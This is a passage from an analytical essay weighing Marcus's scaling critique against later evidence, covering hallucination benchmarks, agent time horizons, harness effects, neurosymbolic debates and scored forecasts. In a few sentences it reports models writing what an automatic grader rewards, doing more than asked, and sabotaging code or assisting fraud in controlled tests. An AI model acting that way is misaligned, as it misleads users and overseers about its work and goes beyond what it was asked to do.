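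| Answer only when sure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

The first strategy scores much higher on the usual measure, although it produces ten times as many false statements. Real models show the same pattern. According to IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, OpenAI's o4-mini looked more accurate than a small GPT-5 model on a test of short factual questions. But o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time, while the GPT-5 model declined to answer more often and made fewer mistakes.

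A better scoring rule would teach a model when to answer, but would not add to its knowledge. Reasoning can supply some of the missing information. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. Reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was not in the training text, however, so the model has to look it up or answer "I don't know".

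Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The practical problem is to stop ChatGPT from guessing while keeping its breadth. They argue that guessing persists because of incentives. Any developer could penalise errors in its own training without waiting for public benchmarks to change.

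### What a hallucination rate measures

Models with similar abilities do differ widely in how much they guess. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, lists their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |

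Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, bases these rates only on the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Each rate is the share of those questions that the model gets wrong, rather than partly right or leaves unanswered. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly in April, more than any other model. If it got 86% of the rest wrong, that was about 37% of all the questions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. GPT-5.5 scored 20, which matches these figures and placed it third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26.

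A low rate does not mean that a model knows much, because a program that declined every question would score zero. In August the lowest rate recorded by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

It is hard to build a model that knows many of the answers and declines to guess at the rest. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that an unreleased Google model did both in November on a new version of the test. It had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the figures are right, it gave false answers to at most 2.3% of the questions. That would be strong evidence that developers can train models not to guess, but the figures come from a small news site's report about a model the public cannot yet use. Artificial Analysis warns against reading lower net scores on the new version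 as a decline in the models, because it drops questions that had become too easy.

HalluHard, a benchmark by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, tests something closer to professional use. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes its 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the systems tested, hallucinating in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search. These models date from late 2025, and the researchers chose sensitive subjects, so the figures don't show how often a current chatbot makes errors in ordinary conversation.

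Larger models did better on this test. The rate fell from 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku to 60% for Claude Opus. This counts against Marcus's expectation that larger models would become more fluent without becoming more truthful, although even 60% is a high rate. Search, the kind of added component Marcus had recommended, helped more than size did.

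Search also changed the kind of error that remained. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's references that were wrong from 38.6% to 7%. But even with search, 29.5% of the model's claims failed a stricter check of whether the source supported what the model said about it. A reader who clicks on a link and finds a real paper may stop there and miss the mistake.

### Invented cases in court

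According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on attorneys who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations.

The eightfold rise shows that better models have not ended the problem in practice, but it does not show that models hallucinate more than they did. More lawyers now use them, opponents and judges have learned to look for fabrications, and nobody knows how many filings written with AI were sound. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute and has a professional duty to do so, yet in these cases nobody did so before filing. By contrast, the ChatGPT mistakes that programmers overlooked in the Stack Overflow study were hard to spot.

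### A hundred steps at 99%

Because errors compound, even a 99% success rate per step is too low for long unsupervised tasks. The chance of completing a hundred independent steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

In lectures in 2023, LeCun argued that language models are unreliable because their errors accumulate. Each token, he said, has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. However small $e$ is, this probability falls towards zero as the answer gets longer. He concluded that the fault is built into systems that write one token at a time, and that only a major redesign would remove it.

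The formula assumes that a mistake can't be corrected. People make mistakes throughout long tasks and still finish them, because they notice many of the mistakes and fix them. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step but catches and repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step, and it completes a hundred steps about 90% of the time. Reasoning models can correct some of their errors, since they can write out a step, reject it and try another. An agent that writes software can also run it and read the error messages.

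*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study in which METR introduced time horizons, provides some direct evidence of such recovery. It compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model was markedly better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that did not work. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback, which is when mistakes are hardest to notice. LeCun's argument is therefore too strong as a proof about all language models, but it describes well what happens when a system can't tell that it has made a mistake.

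### The half-life of an agent

METR's data also allow a test of how errors accumulate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall as tasks get longer, like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope, and its 50% time horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

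Under this model, the horizon for a success rate $p$ is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon:

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

For an 80% success rate the fraction is 0.322, and for 99% it is about one seventieth. Ord found that this simple curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable number. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from failures.

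METR's later measurements fit the model poorly:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5 h 09 min |

Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 9% of its 50% horizon, and Mythos Preview's was at most 19%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the gap for Mythos Preview could be wider. Both models failed on fairly short tasks more often than they would have at a constant failure rate.

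In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve in which the fraction above becomes

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

When $k$ is 1, the result is the half-life model. A lower value means that the risk of failure appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values near 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon. The value for agents had hardly changed as models improved. Newer agents had a lower risk of failure at every point, but their success rates fell with task length in much the same way as those of older agents.

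### Falling risk or uneven tasks?

A declining risk would be good news for long projects, because an agent that had worked for an hour without failing would be more likely to get through the next. But the curve can have the same shape if tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 20 hours and the other half a half-life of one hour, each with a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon for the mixture is 3 hours 14 minutes and the 80% horizon is 41 minutes, or 21% of the 50% horizon. On long tasks most of the successes come from the easy half, so the risk appears to fall even though it is constant within each task.

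Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a single curve of this kind cannot show which of the two explanations is right, and that a curve like METR's could arise even if the risk rises during a task. Repeated runs can help, because they show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Zhao used repeated runs of five leading models in METR's older data and found evidence against a falling risk. That finding depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and on METR's newer data the result changes with how METR obtained its human task times.

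In the repeated runs, agents also tended to succeed consistently at some of METR's tasks and fail consistently at others of the same length. A 50% success rate is therefore not much like tossing a coin for each task. Zhao cites an analysis in which all runs of a task agreed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Another analysis found that the 50% horizon becomes about 2.3 times shorter if an agent has to succeed four times out of four. It would become four times shorter if the failure rate were constant and tasks of the same length were equally hard.

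This looks more encouraging than the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, but they used different tasks and a severe formula, in which one failure in five runs lowers a task's score to 0.36. If failures cluster, a company that uses an agent for the same few jobs can find out which ones it handles. But for new jobs, the user has to rely on the agent's own confidence, which on GAIA was no better at distinguishing failures from successes than it had been two years earlier.

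### The same task and the hardest task

Whether reliability has kept pace depends on whether one compares tasks of the same length. On that measure, it has improved greatly. The 80% horizon was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, and just over three hours for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the task suites differ, but the best model of early 2025 completed hour-long software tasks about half the time, and such tasks are now well within the 80% horizon.

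Reliability still lags capability on the hardest tasks models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon and that both doubled about every 207 days. If the two keep growing at the same rate, models will always become reliable at a task a fixed number of doublings after they first succeed at it. For Mythos Preview the lag is at least 2.4 doublings, which is more than nine months if horizons double every four months. People who try a new model on the hardest tasks it can do will keep finding it unreliable, even as last year's hard tasks become routine.

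Many jobs need much more than 80% reliability. METR's study had too few tasks to estimate horizons confidently even at 95%, and Ord notes that two curves fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the half-life formula gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes while Hamilton's curve with $k$ at 0.6 gives less than a minute, and nobody can currently say which is closer.

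### Doing what the user meant

An agent can also carry out every step correctly on the wrong task. Users made this complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra soon after its release in November 2026. Every, a company of about thirty people who try new models on their own work before release, reported that none of its staff loved the model and that it stopped too soon when they asked for complete programs. Altman called the model's capability extraordinary but conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead" on making its models nice to work with.

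One commentator who collected such reactions judged that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. He also thought it tended to do more than it was asked and to write what an automatic grader would reward. His judgment rests on mostly informal reports, and these disagree. Several people who used Astra for mathematics or code review were delighted with it. In tests published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, it scored 37.6% on a measure of alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks.

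Reactions from a model's first days come from people who chose to post, and many of them were comparing it with a rival they already knew how to use. These reactions cannot establish how often Astra misunderstands a request. Users' workarounds are more informative, because people spent time on them. Some users had stopped talking to Astra directly and instead used another company's model to give it narrow, well-defined problems and check that it stayed on task.

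## Did the progress come from scale?

GPT-6 Astra differs from GPT-3 in much more than size, so whether scale produced the progress depends on what counts as scaling. In the narrow sense that Kaplan and colleagues studied in 2020, scaling means using more parameters, text and computation in pre-training, when a network learns to predict text. A broader sense covers all training computation, including the reinforcement learning that now follows pre-training. The broadest sense also covers the computation that a finished model uses while it answers. One can credit scale with most of the progress since 2022 in the broadest sense, but with much less in the narrow one.

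Computation used for experiments fits none of these senses. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went into experiments, not into final training runs or answers for users. Companies use these experiments to find better methods, so even progress in methods can depend on having a lot of computers.

### What developers added

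OpenAI was already training models on human feedback in 2022. This training takes much less computation than pre-training, and it mainly changes which answer a model gives out of those it could give.

In late 2024, developers began releasing models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained the simplest version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. The model receives a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution. Training then uses the grade for that solution to adjust every step that led to it. Nobody has to write out the right steps, so the model can find some that weren't in its training text. But it learns nothing until it finishes an attempt, so each lesson takes a lot of computation. The method also needs a clear way to grade answers, which exists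 for a sum or a computer program but not for a letter of condolence.

This training produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length without a special prompt. Users can get better answers from them by letting them reason longer, without changing the parameters.

Search tools give a model facts it never learned, and a code interpreter lets it calculate exactly by running programs it writes. Infobae's *La IA se volvió más confiable este año* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis, describes a study in which ChatGPT got about a third of medical calculations wrong. With a purpose-built calculator, the GPT models reached 95% accuracy. Infobae also puts their accuracy without the calculator at 4.8%, which contradicts the first figure, so the size of the gain is unclear.

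A harness can also make a model check itself. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which leaked in March 2026, contained instructions for the model to treat its memory as a hint and to check facts against the user's code.

Readers can compare two of these additions in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports runs of Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the notes that Astra writes. The other harness, an adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories.

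| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, Astra's score rose sharply with more reasoning from the low setting upwards, although it did better with none than with a little. With the adapter, it scored almost perfectly at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens in the runs that succeeded in both harnesses. Better bookkeeping therefore raised the score while reducing the computation used to answer, so this improvement did not come from scaling in any of the three senses.

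Training made a large difference too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%, far below Astra's worst result. But OpenAI has revealed too little about Astra for outsiders to say how much of that gain came from more computation and how much from better methods.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came close to a test of scaling in the narrow sense, because it used about ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. Yet in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

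The scaling laws predict only a modest gain from a tenfold increase in computation. Each whole-numbered GPT had used about a hundred times as much computation as the one before, so a tenfold increase was half a generation, as the name GPT-4.5 suggests. If a developer divides the increase evenly between network size and training text, as DeepMind advised, the network becomes 3.2 times as large. Given enough text, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues then predicts that loss will fall by about 8%, compared with 30% between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

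In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow checked whether GPT-4.5 had fallen short of the trend. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so their differences should reflect size more than new methods. Extrapolating from their benchmark scores, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as its extra computation would predict. This suggests that pre-training still worked but now brought little improvement for its cost. However, GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4, and if OpenAI's methods had improved in that time, size contributed less than the comparison implies.

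GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks. Before the reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for later training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods can match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, though the reduction varies with the benchmark. In its illustration, a developer spends $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, and still spends $2 million on later training.

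In that illustration, tripling the later training adds $4 million, while tripling the pre-training adds $400 million. Epoch AI judged tripling the later training to be at least as useful as tripling the pre-training. This cost advantage cannot last long, because by one estimate computation for the later training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from a hundredth of the pre-training computation to an equal amount in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training computation than GPT-4.5.

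GPT-5 is thus good evidence that progress no longer depended on ever larger pre-training. It is only weak evidence that computation had stopped mattering, because OpenAI had greatly increased the computation it used for reinforcement learning, and its total spending on computation for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies followed a recipe that was sure to give some return. He said that text for pre-training is finite and that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Developers had moved on to scaling reinforcement learning, but he said, "I wouldn't even call it scaling", because he thought the question was now how to use computation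 productively.

Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view. His company had raised $3 billion, while public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5 billion to $6 billion a year, so he needs good ideas to count for more than size. The view also has historical support. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people had validated it with more and more computation. If a method takes little computation to invent but shows its value only at scale, there is no clear way to divide the credit between the idea and the scale.

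Developers are also still working on pre-training. R&D World reports that OpenAI finished a new pre-training run, codenamed Spud, in 2026. Brockman said that better pre-training makes all the later steps easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns by trial and error.

### Overall progress did not slow

Many people saw GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation. Wildeford's *GPT-5* reports that the consensus among testers he trusted was "an incremental improvement", and one of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no difference in his mathematical work. Marcus pointed out that users had found the usual ridiculous errors within hours. But the people who saw stagnation were comparing GPT-5 with models released only months earlier. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a small step between two products does not mean that AI progress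 has stalled.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index supports that argument. The best score on it has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The faster growth began around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which suggests that these methods more than made up for the smaller gains from pre-training.

The index cannot show what caused the rise. It may also make the new methods look better than they are, because a benchmark needs answers that someone can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on problems with such answers. Marcus complained in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, a post from early 2025, that the reasoning models had improved mainly in areas such as programming and mathematics, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been better than their predecessors at nearly everything.

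### Did neurosymbolic AI win?

Marcus credits much of this progress to the methods he had recommended. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025), he argues that a language model that calls a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic by definition, and quotes Chollet as agreeing. He adds that reasoning models like OpenAI's o3 borrow symbolic techniques such as search. His main evidence is a graph from the launch of Grok 4, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI, which shows scores on a difficult exam levelling off as training computation grows, then rising sharply when the model can use tools.

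The graph supports Marcus on the value of tools. It is weaker evidence about scale because, as he acknowledges, the units of computation were unclear, and because the scaling laws had always predicted a smaller return from each additional unit. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, mocked hybrids and said that recent progress had not come "from people putting programs inside". Marcus has a fair point against him, since adding a code interpreter is a way of doing that.

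After the Claude Code leak, Marcus went further and argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He cites a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, which he considers classical symbolic AI. But almost any large program is full of if-then rules, including the web browsers in which people used ChatGPT in 2022. The leak also doesn't show how much each part of Claude Code contributes. To find out, someone would have to run an old model in the new harness and a new model in a bare one.

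Direct comparisons support hybrids better, at least on suitable tasks. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in Nature, the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to answer questions about arrangements of objects with 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports a Tufts University study in which a hybrid with a symbolic planner achieved 95% on a robot version of Tower of Hanoi, against 34% for a learned system. But Tower of Hanoi, like Go, suits symbolic methods far better than most everyday tasks do.

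Sutton still disagrees. He told Nature that his bitter lesson applies to today's AI, and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". On this reading, it matters whether the symbolic element is built by hand or learned. Engineers supply the Python interpreter, but the model learns in training when to use it and what program to write. Marcus contends that developers are building this capacity in "rather than learning it", which is true of the interpreter but not of the skill of using it. He says himself that the model's ability to write code depends heavily on similarity to its training examples.

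Astra's games made the disagreement clearer. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes in a compact notation it invented as it played. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms on the screen. Other notes recorded the player's position, or which point on the screen operated which control. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none as precise. When it studied GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earlier in the year, the models often got the local effect of an action right but the world model wrong.

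Marcus (2026) published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September, the day of the model's release. He called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic world models, but he described his post as "VERY tentative" and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

Astra vindicates Marcus's belief that explicit symbols help a system deal with unfamiliar situations. But it fits poorly with his belief that people must build symbols into networks, because Astra devised this notation itself, which is the kind of discovery Sutton wanted to leave to the machine. Both conclusions are tentative, because OpenAI may have trained Astra on a great deal of material produced by symbolic programs, as Marcus suspects most developers now do. In that case, people would have had a larger part in the result.

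The dispute is hard to settle partly because "neurosymbolic" is so loosely defined. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls the field a "broad church". In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), d'Avila Garcez, who co-wrote an early manifesto for hybrid systems, defines it more narrowly, as an alternative to chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its steps), alignment by reinforcement learning and ever more computation. By that definition, reasoning models are largely what the field was supposed to replace.

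Marcus was already using the broad meaning in his 2022 article for Nautilus, where he counted AlphaGo as a hybrid. He also wrote that embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent words, "look remarkably like symbols". But if embeddings count as symbols, GPT-3 had them too, and the advice to add symbols rules out very little. Marcus's stricter requirement was that a system should also manipulate its symbols by general rules, as algebra does.

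Neural networks may develop symbolic structure in training, without anyone building it in. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, Smolensky (2026) reports replacing the process by which trained networks form their internal representations with an equation that describes a symbolic structure, and finding that the networks behaved largely as before. The result held for language models working on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, and altering the structures changed the models' behaviour in targeted ways. If the result holds more widely, Marcus was right that intelligence needs symbolic structure, and the advocates of scaling were right that training can produce it.

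### Results that would tell the readings apart

Both readings are compatible with models doing better with tools, so that finding can't decide between them. A more useful test would compare old and new models without tools. If symbolic tools explain most of the progress, the new models should be only slightly better. Astra far outscored GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3 without a place to run code, which ARC Prize offered only in a separate set-up. That result counts against the prediction. Marcus could answer that the written notes served as a tool. A tester could check this by deleting or scrambling the notes.

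Harnesses offer another test. If Sutton is right, developers should be able to remove hand-written rules from programs like Claude Code as models improve, without losing performance. If Marcus is right, those rules should remain useful, and better ones should keep improving performance. The adapter that helped Astra so much doesn't clearly support either view, because people designed it, but it manages memory in general and contains no knowledge of the games.

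Testers would also need to change one thing at a time. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, explains that his earlier agent for ARC-AGI-3 combined three ideas, so nobody could tell which accounted for its performance. He then compared four nested versions of the agent, and claims about Claude Code need a similar experiment.

The readings also differ about tasks that no program can grade. Marcus expects Astra to do best where answers are verifiable and to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". If reinforcement learning on checkable problems teaches general skills, the gains should carry over to open-ended tasks too. Sutskever partly supports Marcus, since he thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But he infers that people have a better way of learning, rather than more built-in knowledge,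 because they also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either.

### How broad was the "wall"?

Marcus's best-known claim against scaling is the title of his Nautilus article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In early 2025 he wrote that one of the article's key claims was that "pure scaling of LLMs" would not lead to AGI. That July he added that he had meant scaling "as it was then defined", which was using more pre-training data and computation.

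The article's original wording partly supports Marcus. The passage on scaling is about OpenAI's plan to gather more data and apply deep learning on a larger scale, and he later recommends "hybrid AI, not deep learning alone". He did not claim that neural networks had no further use. But the phrase "pure scaling" does not appear in the article, the title refers to deep learning as a whole, and his examples include radiology and driverless cars. He also predicted that deep learning would be "only a tiny part of what we need to build". Networks that learn to reason by reinforcement learning are still deep learning, so their success counts against that prediction, though not against the narrower claim about pre-training.

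Marcus's later criticism sometimes went beyond pure scaling. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) wrote that generative AI as a whole "will soon flame out", but would not disappear completely.

Marcus also made a claim about timing in the article, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and were "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". This wording is more cautious than the article's title. GPT-4 came out a year later, trained with roughly a hundred times as much computation as GPT-3, and Marcus himself calls it a giant leap across the board. So in March 2022, even the narrow kind of scaling had at least one large gain left. He has since said that he wrote the article too soon, but only in the sense that "the world wasn't ready" for it. He did concede that he had not anticipated how well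 a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for compiling reports from the web, might work.

The narrower claim has held up much better. Developers came to rely on new methods, and the resulting models still make some of the errors Marcus described. This doesn't prove that pre-training alone could never have been enough, because developers changed course when they found something cheaper. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from July 2026, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working any time soon. GPT-4.5 showed that another tenfold increase in pre-training was expensive for the improvement it brought. No published result has shown a wall, meaning a point beyond which more spending brings no improvement.

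## Whose forecasts came closer?

"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" gave no date or measure for its forecast, so people can still argue about whether it came true. Other forecasts in the dispute are easier to score, but some could come true far more easily than others. A prediction that a model "will still make stupid errors" comes true if the model makes a few, whereas a prediction that AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 fails if no such AI exists by then. A forecast is also a poor test of a theory if the rival theory predicts the same thing.

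### Seven predictions about GPT-4

In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022, Marcus made seven "dark predictions" about GPT-4, which was released less than three months later. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown" and expected great excitement, then closer inspection, then a recognition that many problems remained, which is roughly what happened.

Marcus's first prediction was that GPT-4 would make "shake-your-head stupid errors" that nobody could fully anticipate. It did, and in the Boston Consulting Group experiment even professionals could not tell which tasks it would get wrong. But Marcus did not say how many errors it would make, and Alexander expected such errors too.

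Marcus next predicted that GPT-4 would solve many items from earlier tests but that its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would stay unreliable, especially in long and complex scenarios. Both predictions fit GPT-4, which answered all fifteen of the prompts Alexander had used but scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning on a scale Marcus later helped write. The prediction about mathematics no longer fits the best models, since Astra solves nearly all of a set of research-level problems.

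Marcus was also right that hallucinations would remain common, as they still are in 2026. He also predicted that they would increase the risk of misinformation, and that bad actors would eventually copy much of GPT-4 without its safeguards. Within two years several companies had matched GPT-4, and some had published their models' parameters for anyone to use. When Marcus reviewed his record at the end of 2024, he wrote that AI-generated misinformation had spread but had so far done less damage than he had feared.

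Marcus's fourth prediction was that one could not "reliably hook up" GPT-4's output to downstream programs, such as a database or a virtual assistant. Judging it takes more care, because models now routinely operate other programs.

Suppose a customer types "move my Friday flight to Sunday". The model must write a command in exactly the format that the booking system accepts, perhaps the name of an operation followed by a booking number and a date. The command must also do what the customer wanted. The system will reject a command with a missing bracket, but it will carry out one with the wrong Sunday, leaving the customer with the wrong ticket.

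Marcus was right that GPT-4 would not follow formats reliably, but wrong about its successors. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that a GPT-4 version from June 2023 had followed complicated formats less than 40% of the time in its tests. A newer model did so every time, because OpenAI had trained it further and added software that blocks any token that would break the format. Marcus could call that software a symbolic component, but it also helps provide the dependable connection to other programs that he said builders would not get.

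Marcus's prediction has held up better on whether agents do what the user wants. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations among the newer airline agents they tested. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin spent three hours "babysitting it" (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Even so, this prediction has aged worse than most of the others, because it implied that people would struggle to build useful products of this kind. Programming agents, which edit files and run commands all day and can often correct their own mistakes, are now a large business.

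Marcus's fifth prediction was that GPT-4 "by itself" would not be AGI. For example, he said that without outside aids it would not reliably drive a car or beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy. Few people had expected it to do either. He took more of a risk when he called GPT-4 a "turbocharged pastiche generator". That description is hard to apply to a successor that works out the rules of unfamiliar games.

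Marcus made a safe prediction that alignment, getting machines to act on human wishes and values, would remain unsolved. Many people at the laboratories would have predicted the same. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) mentions research by Anthropic in which advanced systems sabotaged code and assisted fraud in controlled tests.

The two sides disagreed most clearly on the seventh prediction. Marcus wrote that scaling alone would be useful "only to a point", and that within a decade the field would turn to combining language models with "a wide range of other techniques". The decade ends in December 2032, but much of this has already happened, since developers now rely on search, code interpreters and elaborate harnesses. He also expected trustworthy AI to contain "more built-in knowledge", but there is less sign of that.

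Just before GPT-5's release in August 2025, Marcus reissued the list. He disclosed that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" throughout and trimmed a few lines. The cuts included the lines on medical advice and on bad actors copying the model. He also added agents to the products that would disappoint their builders. He wrote that he had been "right on the money" the first time. A list of faults that fits both models equally well does not measure the difference between them. That difference was large under the definition of AGI that Marcus signed two months later.

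### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

Marcus's predictions for 2025 are easier to score because they had a deadline and he sorted them by confidence. Two days before making them, he had agreed to a bet on ten difficult tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. One of the predictions refers to that bet.

| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
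| No AGI | High | Right by any demanding definition |
| No single system solves more than four of the ten tasks | High | Right by Marcus's own count |
| Hallucinations and reasoning errors persist | High | Right, but with no threshold |
| Little or no profit from AI models | High | Right for Anthropic, which made a large operating loss |
| Valuations of major AI companies could start to fall | Medium | Wrong |
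| Perhaps no model that is a huge leap in every area | Low | Mostly right |

Contrary to the forecast, valuations rose sharply. OpenAI raised money at a valuation of over $150 billion in 2024, and DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* put its valuation at $500 billion by November 2025. As for the forecast in the table's last row, testers did call GPT-5 an incremental improvement, but the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising as fast as before.

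In most of his high-confidence predictions, Marcus expected current conditions to continue, such as copyright lawsuits, rising power consumption, and driverless cars in only a few cities. Such forecasts are usually right over a single year. He still deserves credit for them, because other people were forecasting drastic change. He presented the list as a reply to Elon Musk, who had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

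### Alexander's five probabilities

Marcus gave no probabilities for GPT-4, so nobody can check whether his confidence was justified. In a June 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had given a probability for each of five statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Probability | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
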